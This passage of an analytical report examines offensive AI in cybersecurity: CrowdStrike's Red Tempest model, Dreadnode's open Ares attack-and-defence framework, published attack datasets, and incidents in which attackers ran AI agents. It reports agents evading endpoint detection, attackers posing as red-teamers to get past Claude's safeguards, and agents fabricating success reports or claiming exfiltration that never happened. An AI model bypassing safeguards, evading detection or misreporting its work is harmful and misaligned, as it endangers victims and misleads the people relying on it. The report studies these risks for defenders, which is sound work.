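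CrowdStrike will control access to the standalone models through Project QuiltWorks, a coalition it launched in April to help organisations fix the many software flaws that frontier models were discovering (CrowdStrike, 2026). The founding members included OpenAI and the consultancies Accenture and EY. CrowdStrike has not published its rules for deciding who gets the models, such as what proof of identity it requires or which purposes it accepts. OpenAI and Anthropic also vet some users of their cybersecurity models.

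The programme is also a sales channel. On 31 August CrowdStrike (2026) launched Falcon IQ, a product that automates QuiltWorks tasks and is meant to help partners "drive more platform adoption". CrowdStrike therefore has a commercial reason to approve applicants, although it would suffer badly if one of them used Red Tempest in a crime. Published criteria would let outsiders judge how it weighs sales against the risk of misuse.

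CrowdStrike has not said whether a standalone model would run on its own servers, where it could cut off an abuser, or on the customer's, where it would have to rely mainly on contracts.

Bernard said that CrowdStrike would sell the harness separately. This deserves as much attention as access to the model because the harness can run other models, including ones that anyone can download. In a post about joining an industry alliance for open AI security tools, CrowdStrike reports a test of AI systems that search for software flaws. With a generic approach, nearly 80% of the reported flaws were false alarms. CrowdStrike's harness for this task cut that to about 20% with the same class of models. If its attack harness gives a similar advantage, someone could benefit substantially from it without access to Red Tempest.

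So far, CrowdStrike has used Red Tempest commercially in a much narrower way than the launch suggested. By late November, its page on the laboratory listed one initial product, the Frontier AI Readiness and Resilience service, in which Red Tempest reviews code. CrowdStrike's *Frontier AI Readiness and Resilience Service* describes a subscription that searches a defined set of a customer's applications for flaws. The service uses SafeMind alongside other companies' frontier models, and human experts confirm and rank the findings. CrowdStrike says it will base later products on both SafeMind models.

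Code review is a cautious place to start because the model only has to read software, not break into a running network. It is also a weak test of the value of endpoint telemetry, because sensors record what programs do on a machine, and the skill of spotting flaws in source code comes largely from other material. An agent that moves through a replica of a customer's network would be a real test of CrowdStrike's data, but it is not yet on the list of products.

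CrowdStrike's supply of data may grow. On 23 November the company agreed to buy the network-security company Zscaler for about $43.9 billion in shares, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026). The deal still faces regulatory review. If it goes through, CrowdStrike could have records of network traffic as well as endpoint telemetry, and the question of customers' consent would extend to Zscaler's customers.

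### How misuse could arise

There is no public report of anyone misusing Red Tempest. The most serious risk is probably theft of the trained model. A thief could run it without the limits and logs built into CrowdStrike's harness, and CrowdStrike could not withdraw it. CoreWeave's cloud helped train the model and also runs it, so copies may already exist in several places. Each customer or partner that received its own copy would add another place to steal it from.

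How much a thief would gain from Red Tempest depends on its uplift, which nobody has measured publicly. Skilled attackers can already use general-purpose models, and Montenegro notes that open-weight models are catching up at low cost. A stolen Red Tempest would be worth more if it had learned things from private telemetry that public sources don't contain, such as which actions tend to go unnoticed on real networks. A leak would therefore do more damage if CrowdStrike's claims about the value of its data are true.

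Intruders may want the records that SafeMind produces as much as the model itself. Each run on a customer's replica leaves an attack trace, matching telemetry and a list of what the defences missed. An intruder who obtained these would have a tested plan for attacking that customer and might not need an AI model. Like leaked incident logs, the plan would become less useful as the customer fixed the weaknesses. CrowdStrike has not said how long it keeps such records or whether it uses them to train later models.

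An employee with permission to run Red Tempest could cause similar harm without breaking in, by pointing it at an unauthorised target or copying a customer's results. The risk extends beyond CrowdStrike's staff, because consultancies carry out much of the work under Project QuiltWorks. CrowdStrike says its partner network includes more than 10,000 certified professionals. Presumably only a small fraction of them would handle the attack model, but the company has not given a number.

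An approved customer might also misuse the model, or lose its account to someone who does. SafeMind's design offers some protection because, inside Falcon, the models work on a replica built from telemetry, and a customer would struggle to get a detailed replica of a network where it has no sensors. Standalone access weakens this protection because the user could supply the target and the harness.

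Even Red Tempest's code review is dual-use, because it checks the outside software that a customer's applications depend on as well as the applications themselves. Other organisations often use the same software, so a customer could learn of a flaw that affects them too before anyone has fixed it. Coordinated disclosure is the usual answer, and it would work reasonably well here because each flaw has a maintainer to warn. CrowdStrike does not say in its descriptions of the service who reports such flaws or how quickly.

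CrowdStrike has described its safeguards only in general terms. Its harness includes permissions and safety controls, and its test networks let the models attack without endangering live systems. NVIDIA recommends that security experts control the scenarios, the guardrails and how the results are used. These measures are sensible for authorised work, but most of them are separate from the model, so a stolen copy would not include them. CrowdStrike has not said whether Red Tempest itself refuses any requests, and it has published no outside assessment of the model's safeguards.

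## Open attack generators and published attack logs

CrowdStrike keeps both Red Tempest and the telemetry behind it private. Researchers without access to an EDR vendor's customer data must get attack data elsewhere. Some companies and universities publish logs of staged attacks for these researchers, or release software that attacks a practice network and produces new logs on demand. Anyone can download this material, including people who want to build an attacking agent.

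A recent example is Ares, which the security company Dreadnode presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. In Ares, an automated red team attacks a practice network, and an automated blue team investigates the attack. Dreadnode's Jayson Grace and Martin Wendiggensen said in their talk, *Catch Me If You Can*, that they wanted a way to tell whether an automated defender is any good. Grace had spent four years at Meta running exercises in which attackers and defenders worked together. Each exercise took engineers weeks, and testing stopped until someone started the next one.

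### Why attack is easier to grade than defence

Grace and Wendiggensen say that new AI models are visibly better at attack than at defence, and attribute the difference to grading. To test an attacking agent, an examiner can hide a "flag", such as a secret string of text, on a machine and see whether the agent retrieves it. A program can check the answer thousands of times at almost no cost, and developers can use the same check to reward success in training.

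A defender's report is much harder to check, because the grader has to judge whether it identifies the right events, puts them in the right order, explains them correctly and proposes a suitable repair. An analyst who finds one compromised account may have found the least important part of an intrusion. According to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, the judges of a contest for automated forensic investigators had to devise their own way of checking entries because nobody had written a rubric for such work, and several built harnesses to check the contestants' harnesses.

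Checking one task at a time doesn't solve the problem, because errors accumulate. A talk on a SANS Institute programme gives the example of an AI that gets each task right 70% of the time. If an investigation has ten tasks and the errors are independent, the AI will get all ten right in about 3% of cases (0.7^10 ≈ 0.028).

A defender that can act on the network could stop any attack by switching everything off, so evaluations also need to check whether it keeps services available. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) accounted for this in a contest between AI attackers and AI defenders.

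AI does well at defensive tasks that have known answers. *Breaking BOTS*, a talk at a congress of the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, describes agents that solved most of a log-investigation contest in under ten minutes, although the contest normally takes a full day. This suggests that reading logs is less of an obstacle for AI than the shortage of investigations whose answers a program can check.

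Training takes many more graded examples than testing. Grace and Wendiggensen say defenders have enough data to test on but far too little to train on. Microsoft explained the shortage in a May 2026 post about synthetic security logs. Real telemetry is mostly the same harmless activity repeated on many machines, and attacks are very rare. Finding the malicious records, labeling them and reconstructing the whole attack they belong to is expensive. Scripted attacks are easier to label, but they vary too little.

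### How Ares grades a defender

After the red team attacks the practice network, Ares converts a verified record of what it achieved into a marking scheme for the blue team. The scheme covers whatever the red team did, including routes that no human had anticipated. Conventional software, rather than the language model, extracts the record from the output of the red team's tools. If an attacking agent reports that it has taken over the network but the output doesn't confirm this, the system disregards the report.

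The blue team sees only logs and alerts, as a real security team would. It works within limits on time, searches and the amount of text it can process, and it suggests repairs but does not carry them out. Its score depends on whether it finds the right signs of intrusion and ATT&CK techniques, how well its evidence supports its findings, and whether it gets the order of events right. Ares uses the attacker's record only for scoring. CrowdStrike's SafeMind also runs an attacker against a defender, but in NVIDIA's test the defending agent received the attacker's trace.

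An AI attacker behaves differently from run to run, so a higher score may mean that the defender has improved or that the attack was easier. Dreadnode therefore records attacks and replays their logs at the original speed. The defender cannot tell a replay from the live network, so researchers can change the defender and grade it again on the same attack. Replays are also far cheaper than running a network.

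The first version of the blue team failed almost immediately. Two or three broad searches of the logs could return 200,000 tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes), more than the blue team could handle. A leading model sometimes took two or three minutes to respond, and by then the attacker had moved on. The blue team also tended to stop as soon as it found one compromised account.

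Dreadnode then let the blue team improve itself over six cycles. After each set of attacks, it received its score, identified its mistakes, and rewrote its own instructions and its tools' code. Grace and Wendiggensen reported scores for the attacks it practised on and for a held-out set.

| Measure | Training attacks | Held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 55% → 75% | 54% → 72% |
| Accuracy of the timeline | 17% → 72% | 20% → 68% |
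| ATT&CK techniques covered | 42% → 58% | 25% → 62% |
| Signs of intrusion detected | 65% → 73% | 45% → 65% |

The overall score rose almost as much on the held-out attacks as on the training attacks, so the blue team had not just memorised the attacks it practised on. Timeline accuracy improved most, mainly because the blue team began using a model at every step to predict where the attacker would go next. Products such as Broadcom's Incident Prediction give human analysts the same kind of prediction. The average cost of an investigation fell by about a quarter, from about $2.13.

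Coverage of techniques improved by 37 points on the held-out attacks but only 16 on the training attacks. Systems usually improve more on the attacks they trained on, so the two sets may have differed in difficulty, or chance may have played a part. Dreadnode says the held-out attacks looked substantially different from the training attacks, but the same automated attacker presumably produced both in the same lab. A human intruder in a working company could be much harder to follow.

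A high detection rate can also hide important failures. In a 34-minute demonstration, the defence detected 91% of the attacker's actions. But when the attacker stole several credentials, the blue team noticed activity linked to two of the thefts and classified it as routine.

### The estimate of 240,000 attacks

According to Grace and Wendiggensen, the practice lab can produce about 240,000 distinct attack runs. They start with about 300 routes through the network. They get 20 versions of each route, or 6,000 in total, by making the attacker take steps it would not normally prefer. Including failed attacks multiplies this by 5, to 30,000, and branching each run into 8 variants gives 240,000.

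This calculation assumes that every kind of variation is possible on every route. It also counts two runs as distinct even if they share most of their steps. The variations account for a factor of 800 (20 × 5 × 8), and all the runs take place in versions of one lab. A model would therefore learn much less from them than from 240,000 unrelated intrusions.

The figure is also an estimate of what the lab could produce. The demonstration cost $8.41 in agent use, and at that rate all 240,000 runs would cost about $2 million. They would take more than 15 years on a single copy of the lab, although a developer could run many copies at once. A large security company could afford this, but few university groups could.

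Dreadnode includes failed attacks because many real intruders get into one machine and go no further. A defender trained only on successful attacks might not recognise these intrusions. But every Ares run, failed or not, produces both telemetry that could train a defender and a trace that could train an attacker.

### What Dreadnode released and why

Dreadnode released both halves of Ares, together with DreadGOAD, the practice lab. According to the project page, Dreadnode's *Ares*, the software is meant for realistic evaluation of attack and defence, and its MIT licence lets anyone use, modify or sell it for any purpose. According to ThreatCluster's *New Open Source Tools Enhance AI Defense Against Cyber Threats*, a summary of Dreadnode's announcement, existing benchmarks did not reflect how AI performs in realistic autonomous operations, and Dreadnode wanted to help blue-team agents catch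 up with red-team agents.

These are good reasons to publish a test for defenders, but they don't fully explain why the attacker had to be public too. Dreadnode's *DreadGOAD*, the lab's page, warns users to isolate the deliberately vulnerable network from the internet. That protects the people who run the lab, but not an organisation that someone attacks with Ares.

With its replay system, Dreadnode could have made a more limited release, giving everyone the defender, recorded telemetry and answer keys but giving the live attacker only to people it had vetted. Researchers could still have compared defenders on the recorded attacks, but they could not have generated new attacks. The fixed collection would also have become less useful as models were trained on its contents.

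### What other developers released and withheld

Microsoft's 2021 SimuLand project published guides for building a lab and reproducing well-known attacks in it. *Sharing the first SimuLand dataset to expedite research* also released the telemetry from the first scenario, so that researchers could study the attack without building the lab. Microsoft put the logs in Security Datasets, an open collection maintained by a community of researchers, and promised more logs with each new guide. Because the logs came from a lab, there were no customers' attack records to remove. The guides already explained how to reproduce the attacks, so the logs probably gave attackers little extra help.

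The Locked Shields dataset records human attackers on a much larger network. Locked Shields is an annual exercise organised by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, in which teams defend the computers of a fictional country. In *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation*, Dijk, Melella and colleagues (2025) published labelled network traffic and endpoint logs from a trial run before the 2024 exercise, drawn from more than 400 gigabytes of traffic and 6 million log entries. The recording covers about 32 hours and 13,000 network addresses, 372 of which they linked to the attacking red team.

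Dijk and colleagues released the data because a lack of high-quality datasets was holding back automated defence. In their own recording, a widely used detection system raised many alarms when no attack was under way, which shows the need for better detectors. They hope others will use the data to train language models and mention that generative AI is also useful to red teams, but they do not discuss whether someone could train an AI attacker on this dataset. The fictional setting protects real organisations' secrets, but the attackers' behaviour is real, which Dijk and colleagues present as a strength of the data. They caution that attackers outside exercises are subtler and use more strategies.

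Microsoft generates synthetic attack logs without staging an attack. A language model receives an ATT&CK technique and a description of what the attacker did, then writes the log entries the action might have left. In the most effective version, one agent wrote the entries, another criticised them and a third suggested improvements. Microsoft argues that such logs are safe to share because they expose no customer data, but it did not publish the generated logs with its post.

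It isn't clear how useful the logs would be. Microsoft measured the share of expected records that its system produced, so extra records that the attack would never have left did not lower the score. The synthetic entries also differed from real ones in details such as file locations and commands, which limited their use for testing detection rules. Microsoft tried to reduce these differences with further training, but concluded that it would need a substantial amount of labelled data, which the synthetic logs were meant to replace. The collections it used to check its results included Security Datasets, where it had put the SimuLand logs five years earlier.

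In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) carried out attacks on AI agents but made the attacks harmless before recording them. The attacks were meant to mislead the agents, for example through a tampered tool or instructions hidden in a file. The researchers recorded 4,047 sessions, some with attacks and some without. Each record combines the agent's full transcript, the descriptions of its tools and a detailed log of the requests its programs made to the operating system. Earlier work had mostly studied either the agent's messages or the system logs, and King and colleagues wanted to find out whether using both reveals more attacks.

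All the credentials in the sessions were fake, and the "stolen" data went to addresses reserved for examples. King and colleagues took these precautions because a capable agent might escape its isolated environment. They promise to release the collection and their trained detectors once a journal or conference accepts the paper. The fake credentials prevent the records from exposing anyone's accounts, but unless the researchers edit the transcripts before release, readers could still learn from them how an attack misled the agent.

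Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) decided item by item what to release for *MOBILECYBENCH*. Their benchmark tests whether AI agents can find flaws in 13 Android apps, including flaws nobody knew about when the test was designed. To grade the agents, they wrote 495 "probes", small programs that check whether an attack has broken a rule the app should enforce. For instance, a home-automation system can unlock the front door when the owner's phone arrives, so no other app should be able to change the phone's recorded location. Writing the probes took about 30 hours per app, so grading attacks can also be laborious when it involves more than checking for hidden flags.

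The work uncovered 23 previously unreported flaws. Zhang and colleagues reported them all to the apps' maintainers, who had fixed 7 and acknowledged another 5 by the time of the paper. They then released the harness, the test environments and all the probes, along with paired vulnerable and repaired versions of the software for five of the flaws that were already public. They withheld the other pairs and the agents' exploits and run logs because this material would give attackers working exploits against the versions tested. They plan to release the remaining pairs as fixes come out.

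Run logs are attack traces, so withholding them also withholds the data best suited to training an attacker. Zhang and colleagues do not give this as a reason. Their stated reason will weaken as users install the fixes, but the traces will remain useful for training.

The protection is also incomplete, because other people can run agents on the published benchmark and produce their own logs. The best agent, which used a commercially available model, broke at least one rule in 7 of the 13 apps when it controlled a malicious app on the victim's phone and had no source code. It had two attempts of up to two hours at each app.

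### Whether the material was already public

People who release attack tools or data often argue that the material was already public. That argument is plausible for Ares, whose lab is a modified version of Game of Active Directory, a free practice network that a tester at Orange Cyberdefense created to train new colleagues. The creator told Help Net Security (*GOAD*) that teachers in Australia and Brazil had adapted it for their classes. *The AI offensive security boom* (2026), by the security company Hadrian, counted 70 open-source AI penetration-testing tools by March 2026, compared with fewer than five before GPT-4. Zorz (2026) reports in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* that attackers already use AI frameworks of this kind. One more tool may make little difference to someone who can already choose among 70.

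This argument leaves out the work of collecting, checking and labelling data. Microsoft describes that work as slow and costly, and it released the SimuLand logs so that researchers could skip part of it. An attacker who downloads a finished dataset skips it too. The form of public information also affects what people can do with it. Saebo and colleagues, for example, found that proofs of concept helped AI models build exploits.

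Dreadnode's lab can change the names, accounts and structure of the practice network so that a model cannot rely on a published walkthrough it saw in training. Dreadnode evidently thinks models may have learned the original lab's attacks from public sources, which supports the claim that the material was already available. But the altered networks also let Ares generate attack runs that exist nowhere else, which counts against that claim.

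The argument therefore needs testing against each part of a release. It works well for the SimuLand logs, which recorded well-known attacks that Microsoft had already explained. It is weaker for the Locked Shields data, because nobody could assemble a labelled record of that exercise from public sources. It would have been false for most of the flaws found with MobileCybench. Zhang and colleagues made public availability a condition for releasing each vulnerable version of an app, rather than an excuse for releasing everything.

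### Whether defenders need the data more

A better defence of these releases is that defenders lack attack data more than attackers do. An attacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked and can build up traces by practising. A defender who misses an intrusion may never learn of it, so it may never become a labelled example. Dijk and colleagues had to run a large exercise, with human attackers and a purpose-built network, to get about 32 hours of labelled data. An attacker can get graded results with far fewer resources by trying to retrieve a hidden flag from a practice machine.

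This reasoning is most convincing for logs from the defender's side, which are more useful for training a defender than an attacker. The SimuLand and Locked Shields releases are this kind of data.

The case is weaker for traces and for software that generates them. Dreadnode's experiment showed that a defender can improve with automatically graded attacks, but it did not measure how much an attacker could improve in the same lab. Dreadnode says attack is easier to grade than defense, so an attacker might gain more from equal access. *Establishing Systems Level Competitive Leaderboards for Network Security* proposes contests between autonomous attackers and defenders on realistic networks. Such contests could help show who gains more if organizers recorded how much each side improved as well as which side won.

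Even if defenders gain more overall, the gains may not reach those who most need protection. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the dual use gap*, points out that small organisations, local governments and the volunteers who maintain open-source software may lack the expertise to use new defensive tools. Few of them could train a detector on the Locked Shields data or run Ares against a copy of their own network. They would benefit mainly if a vendor built the results into a product they already use. Large EDR vendors have plenty of private data, so published data is probably most useful to smaller vendors and university researchers.

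## Attackers' use of security-testing tools and AI agents

People usually publish attack tools for security testers, but attackers use them too, and did so long before AI agents existed. In 2020 the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future identified more than 10,000 control servers, the machines attackers use to direct computers they have broken into. According to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*, the software Recorded Future found most often was Cobalt Strike and Metasploit, both made for penetration testing.

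Hilt and Zahravi, in *Red Team Tools in the Hands of Cybercriminals and Nation States*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, list about fifteen open-source testing tools that state-backed hacking groups have used. They range from programs that extract passwords to software for controlling a machine remotely. (One of these is called Ares but has nothing to do with Dreadnode's Ares.)

Hilt and Zahravi describe three ways in which attackers use such projects. Some run the tool unchanged, which is easy but risky, because security products tend to recognise popular tools. Others adapt the code, and others just read it to learn a technique. Techniques can spread quickly this way. In December 2017 two researchers at a security conference presented a new way of disguising malicious programs, and example code soon appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. By April 2018 Kaspersky had found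 ransomware that used the technique.

Publication also helps defenders, who can study the same code and write detection rules for it. Hilt and Zahravi, for example, use software that watches GitHub for attack tools that suddenly become popular. They counted 147 new projects on "post-exploitation" (what an intruder does after getting in) in 2018 and 255 in 2023. These counts don't show how many attackers used the projects, or what those attackers would have done without them.

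### The malware laboratory that Sophos found

In May 2026 the security company Sophos noticed an unfamiliar machine registered under a customer's account. Sophos' endpoint software had raised alerts about malicious files in a test folder on that machine. Investigators traced the files to a laboratory where an intruder was testing attack tools against endpoint security products. The intruder would have needed to run Sophos' product to test tools against it, and this seems to have revealed the laboratory to Sophos.

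Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes three Windows test machines. One ran Sophos' software, one ran CrowdStrike's, and one had no EDR software, for comparison. According to Sophos' later report, *AI Security 2026* (2026), about a dozen AI agents worked in the laboratory through a commercial coding assistant. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 set rules for the others. The agents had instructions to read published security research, label the techniques with ATT&CK, try them on the test machines and report the results. The project produced nearly 80 modules, which tested more than 70 techniques.

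Sophos nevertheless concluded that people directed the work. AI coordinated the tasks and helped with experiments, but the intruder reviewed the results and decided what to change, much as an engineering team would. One component that explored a victim's network looked like an AI agent but chose from a fixed list of actions. Sophos also found no sign of AI in the malware itself.

The agents' reports don't reliably show how well the tools worked. They recorded many failures at first and almost complete success after several rounds, but the test output didn't support this. Rafe Pilling, Sophos' director of threat intelligence, suggested in Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) that the models had probably made up some of what they reported.

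The clearest benefit to the intruder was speed. Sophos estimates that the agents cut weeks of work to days, though it had no comparable project without AI to measure against. Sophos has since linked the intruder to ransomware attacks and data theft, so the project was not just an experiment.

Much of the intruder's material came from the security-testing community. The intruder built the laboratory with Ludus, software for setting up security test environments, and the agents read the blog of SpecterOps, a company that sells red-team exercises. The intruder also described the project as a red-team framework. Sophos thinks this was a way to get around Claude's safeguards, and Pilling said attackers had used the same pretext in several cases over the past year. It works because testers and criminals may make the same requests of a model.

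### JadePuffer

On 1 July 2026 the cloud-security company Sysdig reported what it considers the first documented ransomware operation run from start to finish by a language model. It calls the operator JadePuffer. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent entered an internet-facing server through a known flaw, searched it for passwords and keys, and explored the surrounding network. The agent then attacked its real target, a separate database server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and entire databases, and left a ransom note.

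Clark's evidence that a model was in control comes mainly from the code it sent. The code contained long explanations of why each step was worthwhile, which people rarely write in commands they will use once. The agent also diagnosed its own errors, sending a working correction 31 seconds after a new administrator account failed to log in. And it acted on text "planted" on the target in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. The word "planted" suggests that the first server was a decoy, which would explain why Sysdig could record so much.

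A person still did some of the most important work. Clark reported that the origin of the database server's password was unknown. He later clarified, according to ITPro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*, that a human had set up the infrastructure, found the initial credentials and chosen the victim. Happe and colleagues describe JadePuffer as ransomware "performed entirely by an LLM", which is accurate only for the part of the operation that followed these steps.

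The agent was better at destroying data than at extorting payment. It never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The payment address in the ransom note appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's technical documentation. Clark could not tell whether the operator controlled that address or the model had copied it from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger. The agent also said it had copied the data elsewhere before deleting it, but Clark found no evidence of this.

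Clark concludes that anyone who can pay to run an agent can now run ransomware. JadePuffer supports this conclusion when the goal is to wreck a badly protected database, but a criminal who wants to be paid would have to supervise the agent more closely.

### Thailand's Ministry of Finance

Later in July, the security company Hunt.io and the researcher Bob Diachenko reported an intrusion into Thailand's Ministry of Finance. Between 9 and 13 July, they had found 585 files on a Hong Kong server that the attackers had left open to the public. The files included stolen passwords, attack code, custom malware and the logs of an AI agent. According to *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Diachenko, 2026), the agent largely drove the attack.

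The agent ran on Hermes, an open-source harness released in February 2026. Hermes is meant for general use, not for security testing, and is among the most popular harnesses of its kind. The operator had switched on "YOLO mode", which lets the agent run risky commands without asking for approval.

Five log files show that the agent used a public script to automate its search for ways to gain higher privileges on the ministry's machines. It also listed files and running services. On the operator's instructions, it searched a web directory that held personnel records going back to 2012.

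The AI agent's role was narrower than "largely drove" suggests. The logs cover reconnaissance inside a network that the attackers had already entered, and how they got in is unknown. Hunt.io attributes the malware and the scripts tailored to the ministry's systems to the operator, although AI may have helped write them. Hunt.io found signs that the attackers had compromised several systems, but it could not confirm that some of the scripts had worked and saw no evidence of stolen data. According to The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*, the ministry has not acknowledged the incident.

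The same harness did less well in a second case. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied an operator in China who ran Hermes with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In a session in May 2026, the agent chose a software flaw, downloaded public attack code and searched the internet for vulnerable servers. When the attack failed, it researched other flaws and picked a more promising one. That attack failed too, because the servers it found required a login. In separate attacks using conventional means, the operator stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers.

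### Anthropic's September 2026 report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its section on hacking gives the most direct evidence that attackers use AI agents made for security testers. At least two groups used publicly available attack harnesses such as PentAGI, and Anthropic says several operations ran on such harnesses or modified versions of them.

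Anthropic gives each group a number. These are the main hacking cases:

| Group | Who was behind it | Scale | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Suspected Russian state spies | More than 20 organisations targeted | Ran much of the operation, and rebuilt malware that security products had detected |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking spies, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Searched for unknown flaws in security products, even while the operators were away |
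| GTG-50014 | Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | Data from about 200 customers of a single software provider | Did nearly all the work in that theft |
| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminals | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | Tested websites for flaws and exploited them without supervision |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking political activist | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets | Explored targets, reviewed code and helped write a new exploit |

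Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a Chinese state-sponsored group that used AI to attack about 30 organisations in September 2025 and got into a handful of them. That group had built its own harness. Anthropic now says that this use of AI has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, partly because anyone can download a harness that does much of the same work.

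People usually kept control of the decisions that mattered most to them, choosing the targets, reviewing what the agents had found and deciding how to make money from it. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

According to Anthropic, the attackers relied on stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and fraudulent messages, and none of the operations depended on a new kind of attack. But the attackers worked faster and against more victims. One criminal linked to ShinyHunters went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

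Some of the attackers ran their agents on other people's accounts. The activist used only stolen keys to AI services for a month. The keys' owners paid for the computing, and the activity appeared under their names. An AI company that verifies its customers' identities might not catch someone using a verified customer's stolen key.

### How far incident reports can be trusted

These reports come from organisations that detected the attacks, so careless attackers are likely to be overrepresented. The Thai operation became public because the attackers left a server open. Unit 42 learned of its case because the agent, asked to share files, exposed the operator's whole working directory. Trend Micro also used a badly secured server to reconstruct AI-assisted break-ins at six Mexican government bodies. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private, well-protected machine leaves no records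 with an AI company and may leave no sign of AI in the victim's telemetry.

Sophos says that AI's role in an attack is often invisible in telemetry. It could study the malware laboratory only because the intruder's files were on a machine it could examine. It believes that AI-assisted attacks are more common than any vendor can prove.

Published cases may also make AI misuse look more advanced than it usually is. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases and that they "aren't typical misuse". *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a separate Anthropic study, has a broader sample and uses ATT&CK to classify the activity of 832 accounts banned over one year. It questions whether an attacker's technical skill, or the number of techniques they use, is a good guide to how dangerous they are. Its sample includes only people who used Claude and were caught.

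Most of the companies behind these reports sell security products, and frightening cases help sell them. Anthropic's interest is different because, as Maier (2026) observes in *AI in the Crosshairs*, it is reporting on misuse of its own product and mentions that its newest, more heavily guarded models played almost no part. Anthropic published technical details that other defenders can use to look for the same attackers, but not the full logs that outsiders would need to check its account. Still, the basic facts are probably accurate, because a company has little reason to invent cases of criminals using its own product.

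Uplift is harder to establish, because an incident report can show that an attacker used a tool but not what the attacker would have achieved without it. Anthropic looks at the speed, scale and depth of each operation, which is a reasonable way to describe uplift, but it has no comparable group of attackers who worked without AI. Sophos' estimate of a reduction from weeks to days has the same weakness. Unit 42's case offers a rough comparison, since one person worked both with and without the agent and did better without it. But the two sets of attacks used different flaws against different targets, so the attacks with the agent may have been harder to carry out.

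Uplift from a harness is especially hard to separate from uplift from the model inside it. An attacker who downloaded PentAGI might otherwise have used another public harness or asked a model to write one. The GTG-20006 and GTG-10007 operators built their own workflows. Public harnesses probably matter more to attackers with fewer resources, such as the lone activist, though even that activist could write a custom scanner. Most of these cases predate Dreadnode's release of Ares in August 2026, so they can't show whether attackers have adopted it.

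### Whether established controls are enough

Many security professionals think that familiar precautions can manage the threat. After finding the malware laboratory, Sophos advised installing fixes promptly, requiring more than a password to log in, and running EDR software on as many machines as possible. Sophos sells EDR software, but the cases support most of this advice. JadePuffer got in through a known flaw, and its route into the target included a weakness dating from 2021. In Unit 42's case, ordinary login requirements stopped the agent.

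In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) reports similar views from several experts. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne takes recent AI hacks seriously but objects to people using them to argue that AI will take control of everything. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says companies can monitor their agents, limit their permissions and watch for unusual behaviour, though this sacrifices some speed and capability.

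These experts were responding mainly to AI companies' own models breaking out of tests. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was disputing a prediction that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within a year. Some of the experts' advice applies only to models breaking out of tests. Criminals, for example, will not limit their own agents' permissions, so defenders have to rely on protecting their own systems against them.

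The main objection is that defenders may not be able to apply these precautions fast enough. A new detection rule used to slow attackers down because they had to rebuild their tools. GTG-20006's agents rebuilt theirs automatically, and Anthropic warns that capable attackers could, at least in theory, get around detections faster than defenders write them. Defenders also have less and less time to install fixes. In June 2026 CISA cut its deadline for fixing the most dangerous flaws to three days and cited AI as a reason. Sophos reports that attackers exploited one flaw within 24 hours of somebody publishing a proof of concept.

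The precautions still work where organisations apply them, but many had not applied them even when attackers were slower. An agent makes it easy to search for organisations that are years behind. It is less clear how well the precautions would hold against stronger models, because Anthropic found no malicious hacking that used its most capable models, and the agent that failed in Unit 42's case ran in May.

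### No known case of a model trained on endpoint telemetry

No public case so far involves an attacker using a model known to have been trained on endpoint telemetry. The attackers in Anthropic's report and the laboratory that Sophos found used general-purpose Claude models, and the operator Unit 42 described relied mainly on DeepSeek. Clark could not see how JadePuffer's agent was configured, and logs like those from the Thai intrusion don't show what data the agent's model was trained on. A specialised model can't be ruled out in either of these last two cases, but neither would have required one.

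Attackers already get a great deal of help from general-purpose models, so researchers should measure the uplift from a model trained on attack data against an attacker who has a general-purpose model, not one who has no AI. These cases don't show that a model trained on attack data would add little. Few organisations have the data to train one, and CrowdStrike announced Red Tempest only in September 2026.

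Attackers have also begun to produce their own attack data. The laboratory that Sophos found kept records of how security products responded to each tool, and GTG-20006's agents checked whether products had detected their malware. Such records pair an attacker's action with the defender's response, information that outsiders could otherwise get only from a vendor's telemetry. The agents used these records to improve their tools, but there is no report of anyone training a model on them.

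Some of this data is already on the open internet. Hunt.io's search for other public folders of Hermes output returned 575 results. Hermes is a general-purpose harness, so many of those results may be unrelated to hacking. The files from the Thai ministry, however, were partial attack traces from a real intrusion, and the attackers had published them by mistake.

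## An audit of 54 papers on AI hacking agents

At least two of the groups in Anthropic's September report used attack harnesses that anyone could download. University researchers publish such tools too, usually with a paper that describes how the agent works and how well it did in tests. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) audited 54 of these papers, dated from 2023 to June 2026, to see what the researchers reported about misuse and what they did to prevent it. The researchers acknowledged that their work was dual-use in 57% of the papers and reported a concrete step to reduce the risk in 15%.

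### How Happe and Cito chose and scored the papers

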